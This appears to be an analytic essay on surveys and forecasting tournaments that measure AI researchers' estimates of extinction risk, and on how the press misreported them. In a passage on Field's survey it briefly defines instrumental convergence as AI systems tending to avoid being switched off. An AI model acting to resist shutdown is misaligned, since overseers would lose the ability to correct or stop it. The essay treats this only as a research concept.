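In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Asked an open question about their main worry, only 3% of the researchers named existential risk. Critics of ESPAI can cite this as evidence that its questions create a concern that AI researchers do not have.

The sample was 53% larger than in the 2023 ESPAI round, but the response rate was only 4%, which implies more than 100,000 invitations. AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison, has other criticisms of the study. It says that outsiders cannot check how the researchers chose whom to invite, that the researchers do not seem to have reported any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, and that they apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

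These are reasonable complaints, but they do not explain the low figure. Even if people whose main worry was existential risk had been half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would have been only about 6%. The surveys asked different questions, and this explains most of the difference between 3% and the 51% who gave at least a 10% chance in the 2024 ESPAI round.

An open question about the greatest worry makes respondents pick one. A researcher who gives catastrophe a 10% chance in ESPAI can truthfully name misinformation as her main worry, while a colleague who gives it a 1% chance might name catastrophe because the stakes are so high. So the 3% could be higher or lower than the share of researchers who see a substantial risk.

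Researchers could believe in a 10% chance of extinction and still name another concern in answer to the open question. People don't usually worry in proportion to expected deaths. They worry about what is already happening, what they can do something about and what affects those around them. And since ESPAI counts disempowerment as well as extinction, some of those who answered 10% may not have been thinking of billions of deaths. The open answers still give some reason to doubt the percentages, because a 10% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and an estimate that has no effect on a person's worries may not be very firm.

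Open questions tend to understate how many researchers see a risk, because respondents mention only what comes to mind and leave out concerns they would have agreed were serious if prompted. With a closed question, everyone has to give a number, even people who have never thought about the risk, so a vague impression can look like a considered estimate. Coding the answers to open questions adds some uncertainty, because someone has to decide whether a reply such as "loss of control" or "autonomous weapons" counts as existential risk.

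ESPAI's results show that both patterns can exist in one group. In 2024, as Portfolio reports, 83% of respondents thought that the easier spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Only 46% thought the same about a powerful AI having the wrong goals, and 43% about one causing a catastrophe. The same respondents gave a median estimate of 10% for extinction or disempowerment. If asked for their single greatest worry, most would probably have named something other than extinction.

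Questions about general optimism can hide the same estimates. In 2023, the polling firm Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". According to Grace and colleagues, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic and 17% were pessimistic. Similarly, in that year's ESPAI round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. But almost half of these optimists also gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

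## Forecasting panels, interviews and the test of accuracy

Better sampling and wording would show more accurately what AI researchers expect, but not whether their expectations are correct. Testing that requires comparing old forecasts with later events. Several groups have now made enough short-term predictions about AI for others to score them. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction that way, so it matters how much one can infer about a person's estimate of extinction risk from their record of predicting benchmark scores.

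### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had 169 people estimate the chances of various catastrophes. It chose 89 of them for their expertise on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The other 80 were superforecasters, chosen for their unusually accurate predictions in earlier geopolitical tournaments, and they didn't need to know anything about AI.

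The two groups disagreed sharply about AI. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter gave 0.25% or less and another quarter gave 12% or more, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

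FRI designed the tournament to bring such estimates closer together. Participants exchanged arguments in several stages and could earn money by persuading others. Yet *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views, even though the experts had the opportunity and incentive to tell the superforecasters any fact about AI they were missing. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

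The groups mostly agreed where past data were plentiful. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that their forecasts of global warming were similar, but that they differed on unprecedented events such as a global nuclear war or an AI catastrophe. It also quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, who felt he knew as much about the risk as any expert he dealt with. If that was common, the two groups differed more in outlook than in knowledge.

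### What happened to the short-term forecasts

The tournament also included questions about the next few years. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of these were about AI's performance on tests. Three covered the benchmarks MATH (math competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems performed at that level in July 2025.

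| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Language models improved faster than expected in general, which probably affected all four outcomes, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Multiplying the ratios between the groups' probabilities gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that figure assumes the outcomes were independent.

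The experts' lead on AI may not come from understanding AI better. On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it, and that optimism happened to make their forecasts more accurate on AI.

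Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical participant's forecasts, though still no more accurate than extending the trend. The median's advantage over individuals is a reason to prefer it to one prominent expert's opinion, at least on questions like these.

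The older ESPAI forecasts show errors in the same direction as the tournament's, though few of their dates have arrived. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2016 respondents forecast that AI would match people at translating languages in 2024, writing high-school essays in 2026, driving a truck in 2027, working in retail in 2031, writing a bestselling book in 2049 and working as a surgeon in 2053. In March 2023, about three years before the forecast date for essays, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* reported a top grade for the model on an American high-school history exam that includes essays. The date for translation looks roughly right, and it is too early to score the other four.

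These dates mark a 50% chance, so about half of the milestones should arrive early even if the forecasters are perfectly calibrated, meaning that things they call 50% likely happen half the time. The early arrival of AI that can write essays is therefore little evidence about their accuracy. The 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that passes for a popular musician's new one, and download and fine-tune a language model by itself.

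RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that includes fine-tuning a small language model, provides some evidence on the last of these. Its scores are scaled so that human experts get 1. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a best AI score of 1.13 at the end of 2025, based on five of the seven problems. Machines were thus doing similar work at an expert standard more than two years before 2028. This is consistent with a forecast of "at least 50%", but if the forecast was wrong, it again underestimated the speed of progress.

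Changes in the forecasts between rounds point the same way. The combined date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 and then to 2042 in successive rounds, over only about two years. If a group's forecasts already take into account everything it knows, new information should make the date later about as often as earlier. But two moves in the same direction are too few to prove a bias, and the respondents were not the same people each time.

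The same Epoch AI post scored 421 volunteers' forecasts of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most came through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. They were a convenience sample with strong views. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of it leading to extremely bad outcomes above 10%.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
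|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
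| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The volunteers expected very fast progress and were mostly close on the benchmarks, but they underestimated company revenue by almost half. Part of that error may come from an outdated starting figure in the questionnaire. They also overestimated how much the public would worry, and gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did.

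Within this group, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were no better at forecasting than those who expected it later. A person can predict rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect HLMI to take decades, if they think benchmarks don't measure most of what makes human workers useful.

### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025, FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to run for three years. The panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. Forty-one of the computer scientists were professors, and 20 of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. FRI puts many of the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

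LEAP differs from ESPAI in three useful ways. It surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in the median is less likely to reflect a change in who answers, although members can drop out. It also collects their reasons, which ran to 1.7 million words in the first three rounds. Finally, many of its questions will have definite answers within a few years, so the forecasts can be checked. For example, the experts' median forecast was that driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The public's median forecast was 12%.

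One of LEAP's forecasts already looks too cautious. In 2025, only 23% of its experts and 6% of the public expected AI to saturate FrontierMath, meaning to solve nearly all of it, by the end of 2030. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the benchmark's hardest tier and that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated. Whether this settles LEAP's question depends on the question's exact terms, but most of the panel expected that level of performance to take longer.

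The experts' profession made little difference to their forecasts. FRI compared the four groups in pairs on many questions and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, whereas chance alone would produce about 5%. This counts against the common idea that economists are sceptics and industry staff are enthusiasts. But the industry group included only 20 people from the leading companies, so FRI could easily have missed a difference between them and everyone else.

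The panel's median also doesn't show how widely the experts disagreed. A quarter of them predicted that AI-discovered drugs would account for 10% or less of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, and another quarter predicted 50% or more.

### Forecasting what other people will say

Researchers can check a forecast about ride-hailing against company records, but no instrument can detect artificial general intelligence (AGI), and experts disagree about what would count as AGI. For questions like this, FRI asks for a metaprediction, a forecast of what other people will say. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

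LEAP relies on the panel's judgment instead of Bostrom's. Experts surveyed in April and May 2026 estimated the chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, an AI would have to outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, June 2026) reports that the experts' median estimate was 80%. Assuming that this agreement would come before 2100, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

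The 2050 date is therefore not the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Let *T* be the year in which most panelists first agree. For any year *t* before 2100,

P(*T* ≤ *t*) = P(*T* < 2100) × P(*T* ≤ *t* | *T* < 2100).

For an expert who gives both median answers, the chance of agreement by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% only after 2050, when the second factor reaches 62.5%. Leaving out the condition therefore makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. Multiplying a group's medians is only approximate, because the people who give the median answer to one question may not give it to the other.

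A metaprediction can also differ from what a person believes about the technology. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will refuse to call it that until 2045 should answer 2045. An expected share of votes is also not a probability. FRI missed this distinction in its first summary of LEAP and later corrected the error.

Experts can misjudge what their colleagues believe. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a 2022 survey of computational linguists by Michael and colleagues, asked respondents for their own opinions and for their guesses about everyone else's. Only 17% agreed that larger versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in their field, but respondents guessed on average that 47% would. They also underestimated how many of their colleagues valued ideas from linguistics. Forecasting what a mixed panel will think decades from now is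 much harder than guessing what one's own field thinks today.

Researchers may have misjudged their colleagues because the most enthusiastic supporters of large models were also the most visible. Karger and colleagues found a similar mistake in the tournament, where people strongly convinced of the danger from AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. This matters because FRI also used metaprediction there. It could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so it rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The idea is that people who think hard will converge on the truth, so the truth is the best guess about what others will say. If they instead converge on a number everyone has read in a previous report, the method rewards them for repeating it.

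### Familiarity with the arguments

Interviews can reveal the reasons behind a probability estimate. The researcher Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts in 2022. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) turned common objections from 42 of the transcripts into survey statements. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 took part.

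Field wanted to know whether sceptics had heard the arguments they rejected. One of these is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The abstract states that just 21% "had heard of" the term, which makes the respondents seem less informed than they were.

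People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The gap was wider on the more specific claim that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Of those familiar with scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the others.

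Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The cause could also run the other way, with people who find the danger plausible reading more about it. His sample included about ten AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship he had attended. They knew the terms and were far more worried than the rest. If their familiarity was two points above everyone else's on a scale from 0 to 4, with a typical spread of 1.3 points, they alone would account for more than half of the correlation. It would then be weak evidence about the other hundred people.

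The survey also contained a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have raised concern, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Just 87 people remained by that stage, and each read for less than five minutes, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

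The agreement Field found is also weaker than it looks. While 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 42% said AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. At least 19% must have agreed with both. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, or been reluctant to say that researchers should not be concerned.

### Experts chosen for working on risk

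The MIT group's Delphi study selected people working on AI risks, so its respondents already knew the arguments. Many may have been worried before they became experts, but that does not make them wrong. Toxicologists probably worry more about poisons than other chemists do, and for good reason.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines a catastrophic outcome as one with, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With practical countermeasures in place, the estimates for five risks were still above 10%.

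These percentages are not comparable with the tournament's extinction estimates, because a $100 billion loss could come from a single bad year of cybercrime and would not threaten human survival. The paper says that some experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that small changes to the thresholds could move a risk across the 10% line.

Together, the individual estimates also imply a higher overall risk than they seem to. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The real implied figure must be lower, because the categories overlap and one disaster could count under several. Still, most of the panel probably would not have given such a high answer if asked directly for the chance of any AI catastrophe within five years. Experts rated only the risks they knew about,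 so nobody had to check whether the estimates were plausible together.

The study's short horizon is an advantage. By the end of 2030 it should be fairly clear whether AI has caused a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, although people will probably still disagree about any damage to democracy.

### The dispute over authority

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think none of these groups has special authority on extinction. In their view, forecasters of AI extinction "aren’t drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models". They first made the case in July 2024 and republished it in AI as Normal Technology in September 2026, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, because estimates of this risk were by then influencing policy more than ever.

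Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk of extinction by AI can rest only on personal judgment. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to supply a frequency. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects impact size with frequency. There is no such theory for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the wide range of answers suggests personal judgment is a poor guide here. They read the reasons that tournament participants gave, and found the same sort of speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent machines.

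Their objection is more about how governments justify policy than about forecasting itself. A state that restricts the release of AI models burdens people who can fairly ask why, and "experts said 3%" is not an adequate answer unless the experts can explain the number. They accept forecasts of other matters, and Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable.

Katja Grace agrees that the numbers from her ESPAI respondents are rough, but AI Impacts gives two reasons for collecting them. First, they disprove the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. If that belief were true, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured. Second, governments have to guess anyway, because any decision to speed up or regulate a technology depends on some estimate of its dangers, even if nobody writes the estimate down. Grace would rather have the open guesses of many fairly well-informed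 people than the hidden guess of one official.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objections don't affect Grace's first reason, because it depends only on what researchers believe, not on whether they are right. Her second reason is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that officials can weigh the arguments and evidence directly, and that a percentage adds only false precision. Grace thinks people should often respond to her numbers by urgently studying the problem more carefully, rather than by acting on the exact figures, so the two sides are closer in practice than their titles suggest.

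Other defenders of probabilities stress accountability. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus replied to the original essay that numbers let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director compares regular risk forecasts to the surveys of expected inflation and growth that economists have run since the 1960s. Both can track opinion over time, but extinction forecasts can't be checked for accuracy the way inflation forecasts can, because there is no published figure for the true probability of extinction and there never will be.

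### From benchmark scores to the next century

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that any track record could help. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second greatly overestimates the probability of very rare events, yet the two would get nearly identical scores. Under the Brier score, which squares the difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), they calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

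The number is so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, so luck can obscure the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough on the same assumptions. That is still far more than anyone answers, but researchers could instead ask one person about 300 unrelated events to which they give a 1% chance each. If the estimates are right, the probability that none of the events happens is less than 5%, so if none did, that would be good evidence that the estimates were too high. In principle, this test could therefore detect a forecaster who habitually gives one-in-a-million events a 1% chance. But even a forecaster who passed would have shown skill only with ordinary rare events, such as a particular minister's resignation next week, and might have no insight into AI.

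They also suspect that scoring rules inflate estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens incurs an infinite penalty, so reporting the high end of one's range seems safer. This distorts estimates less than it seems to. Someone who finds 1% and one in a million equally plausible will do best by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is close to the higher figure but is also the probability a person with those beliefs should assign.

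So far, short-term accuracy does not seem to favour either side. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the groups of participants differed so little in accuracy that any relationship would be hard to detect. But nobody can yet use accuracy in the tournament to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to adopt.

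Another reason to expect little from such a correlation is that an estimate of extinction risk combines at least two judgments: how likely people are to build extremely capable AI, and how likely such AI is to kill everyone. Benchmark forecasts bear mainly on the first. Suppose a superforecaster arrived at 0.38% by giving such AI a 50% chance of existing this century. If recent progress persuaded them that it was certain, their estimate would double to 0.76%, about a quarter of the AI experts' 3%. The rest of the gap concerns what such AI would do, and AI's results in maths competitions or its revenue can't settle that question.

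Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned before the tournament began that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including the one about Bostrom and AGI. The extinction forecasts run to 2100, and even then we will learn little from them. If humanity still exists, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the AI experts 97%, which favours the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

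## How survey results are reported and misreported

Errors can also enter after a survey is over, when someone summarizes the answers. Most readers never see the questions, so they have to trust the summary. The opposed headlines about scientists' religion and the problems with Etzioni's poll and the Cybernews poll all arose at this stage. To check a public claim, a reader has to compare it with the question respondents saw and the people who answered it, and look for words that the data do not support.

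### Half of AI researchers

One of the most repeated claims about AI researchers comes from the 2022 round of ESPAI. Katja Grace had come to think that the older question, about "extremely bad" effects if HLMI is built, left the degree of badness unclear. As AI Impacts reported at the time, she added two questions that explicitly mentioned extinction, and a random part of the respondents got one of them. The results come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and from Grace and colleagues:

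| Question in 2022 | People who answered | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect of HLMI | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | less than half |
| Extinction or disempowerment through inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | about half |

In early 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, gave a popular talk about the dangers of AI. Harris told the audience that "50 percent of AI researchers" saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct from our inability to control AI. He was using the last question in the table, the only one with a median of 10%. That question also covered disempowerment, but he presented every answer as an estimate of extinction alone, and he attributed the views of 162 respondents to the whole field.

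BroBible's article on the talk, *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, also left the 10% out of its headline. Without it, the headline understates the result, which its writer probably did not intend. A quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a 0% chance, so about three quarters, not half, thought that AI could cause one.

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay for the New York Times, restored the words about disempowerment but made other mistakes. They described the respondents as "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". AI Impacts had invited people with a paper at either of two conferences in 2021, whatever their rank or employer. The essay also stated that half of those surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of extinction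 or disempowerment "from future A.I. systems". That wording is close to the general question's, but fewer than half of the 149 people who answered that question gave 10% or more. The essay took its result from a different question.

A month later, Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, told readers of TIME magazine that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Later in the article, he attributed this estimate to half of "all" AI researchers. Tegmark, a physicist, had called his own 1997 poll of a quantum workshop highly unscientific.

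Tegmark asked readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. Astronomers could measure the asteroid's path, so their estimates would soon converge, but the 2022 respondents' estimates of the chance of extremely bad outcomes ranged from 0% to 50% or more.

### The 4% rebuttal

In May 2023, Sundin objected in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that only 162 people had answered the question Harris relied on. AI Impacts had contacted 4,271 researchers, so he put the response rate at 4%. He also calculated that 22% of the 738 people who took the survey had answered the question, and called that low too.

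Both percentages are misleading because the survey gave different questions to different respondents. Most of the 738 respondents did not answer the control question because the software never showed it to them. In 2023, 661 people answered the same question. Sundin's method would again have given about 4% (661 out of 18,459), although more than nine in ten of those who saw a question answered it.

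A fairer figure comes from the "extremely bad" question, which the team meant to ask everyone. The 559 people who answered it made up 13% of those contacted. That is below the survey's overall response rate of 17% because many people abandoned the 2022 questionnaire partway through. It is still low, and Sundin could reasonably have complained about it.

He could also have pointed out that with 162 answers, a share of about 50% has a margin of error of nearly 8 percentage points from chance alone. But the result was similar in 2023, when four times as many people responded and 51% of them answered 10% or more.

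Sundin fairly criticized Harris and the others for picking the more alarming of two similar questions. He recommended the "extremely bad" question, which more people had answered, and noted that respondents gave extremely good outcomes a mean probability of 24% and extremely bad ones 14%. He did not mention that 48% of the same people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, which is almost the figure he was trying to refute. These results are compatible because many optimists also see a substantial risk.

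He is right to object to the words "AI researchers". The team invited a random share of the NeurIPS and ICML authors whose addresses it could find, which is a good way to sample those authors but a poor way to sample everyone else who works on AI. Most of those invited did not answer, and those who did may have been more worried than the rest.

Sundin also criticized the opening of the New York Times essay, in which half the engineers who built an airplane give it a 10% chance of crashing. He argued that nobody knew how to build AGI, so there was neither a plane nor a blueprint, and that AI researchers were like the Wright brothers trying to assess the safety of a jumbo jet in 1903. His argument is a reason to distrust the number as a forecast, but it is equally a reason to distrust people who are confident that the danger is small. It is irrelevant to whether Harari and colleagues reported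 the survey correctly.

Later versions of the claim are more accurate. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the 48% to respondents and quotes the phrase "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". It still calls the surveyed authors "attendees", gives the survey's size as 738 without saying that 559 people answered this question, and leaves out the assumption that HLMI will exist. These faults are small, and the page shows that people can raise the alarm without claiming to speak for half the field.

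### The survey and its coverage

Gizmodo covered the 2023 round under the headline *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, which presented a median answer as a joint statement by researchers. The article began with a 5% chance that AI would become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity, but the median answer to the question about losing control was 10%.

Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority thought there was a 5% chance of an existential threat. But 58% gave an extremely bad outcome *at least* a 5% chance, and many went far higher. Semafor also wrote that nearly 58% agreed AI could have catastrophic consequences, which repeats BroBible's mistake. Grace and colleagues found that 64% gave both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes some chance above zero, so at least that many thought an extremely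 bad outcome was possible. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton 2024) said that researchers "overall" put the odds at around 5%. Readers would probably take that for an average, but the mean on the "extremely bad" question was 9%.

Scientific American opened its 2024 article with such headlines but accused the survey of exaggeration. None of the critics it quoted complained about the press. The article summarized the result better than the headlines did, reporting that half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. Its title stated the exaggeration as a fact, though its subheading said only that the survey "may have been biased".

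The most senior critic was Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, who read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts, and that almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. That assumption applied to the "extremely bad" question but not to the three about extinction or disempowerment. The "extremely bad" question produced the lowest share of answers at 10% or above, so it is hard to see how the assumption inflated the results. Answers near zero would also not have supported an alarming conclusion. But Dietterich is a documented case of a researcher who declined because of his opinion of the questions, and that kind of non-response could bias the survey.

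Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He complained that it asked about extinction without naming a mechanism, and that such vague ideas distract people from more urgent harms. He is right that it named no mechanism, but the wording that came closest, which specified human inability to control AI, got a higher median than the general wording. More detail might therefore not have lowered the estimates.

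His second complaint applies more to the coverage, since newspapers could have led with other findings. The team had also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven problems deserved over the next 30 years. According to Grace and colleagues, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 79% said the same of the manipulation of public opinion, and 71% of worsening inequality.

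Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the team had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Earlier evidence that adding venues made little difference does not fully address this objection, because it came from other general AI venues, whose authors may resemble one another more than they resemble ethics researchers. Mitchell had ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email her to ask for more work.

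Grace replied in the article that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers take existential risk seriously. She also said she had written a detailed case against the arguments that AI will drive humanity extinct. She is therefore unlikely to be a propagandist, but the survey's wording may still have affected the answers.

The paper did make some misreporting easier. Its section on extinction or disempowerment has the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", which leaves out disempowerment. One passage gives the share of respondents who put the chance at "greater than 10%", while the abstract has "at least a 10% chance". Only the abstract can be right, because if 51% had answered more than 10% on the control question, the median would have been above 10%, and the paper reports it as exactly 10%. So many people answer 10% that including or excluding them could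 move the share by many points.

### A share that became a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute misdescribed one of its own results. Early in its LEAP project, it showed panelists scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

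Yarrow Bouchard, a member of an online forum, noticed the mistake, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal worked out its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The post distinguishes between the chance of rapid progress, the chance that "rapid" will be the panelists' most common choice, and the share of panelists who will choose it. The report's main text described the first and a footnote described the second, but the survey had asked for the third.

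The numbers can differ a great deal. Suppose an expert expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it if progress is not. If *q* is the expert's own probability of rapid progress, the share to expect is

*s* = 0.9*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*).

An expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance should then answer 36%. An answer of 23% would imply that the expert thinks the chance is only about 4%. The answer and the expert's own estimate are sure to match only if the expert trusts the whole panel to recognise what happened.

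This formula can't recover the experts' beliefs, because nobody knows how they expected the panel to vote, or even which question they thought they were answering. The question text was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and it didn't end with a reminder of what respondents were supposed to answer. One superforecaster admitted that he had misread it.

The institute defended its choice of question by saying it could score a forecast of the panel's votes but not a direct estimate of the chance. Ezra Karger added that this error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that, but replied that only a handful of the 18 questions concerned AI progress in general, and that readers were especially likely to quote this one. A better survey would first ask experts for their own probability, then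 ask them to predict the panel's vote.

The institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, but not every account of the report reflects the correction. In December 2025, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) wrote on his blog that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance" that the world would closely mirror rapid progress. He also left out the word "most" before "closely", which changes the meaning because a scenario can be the closest of three without being close.

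### Three per cent and no concern

Simplification can also make researchers seem less worried than they are. Karanam answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". But the University College London team had asked researchers what worried them *most* about AI, and 3.4% of the 3,718 replies mentioned existential risk.

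The same reasoning would wrongly imply that AI researchers are not concerned about anything, since even the most common worry, malicious use, came up in only 10.6% of replies. Bias came up in 4.5% and privacy in 4.0%. Yet only 1.4% of respondents wrote that nothing about AI worried them.

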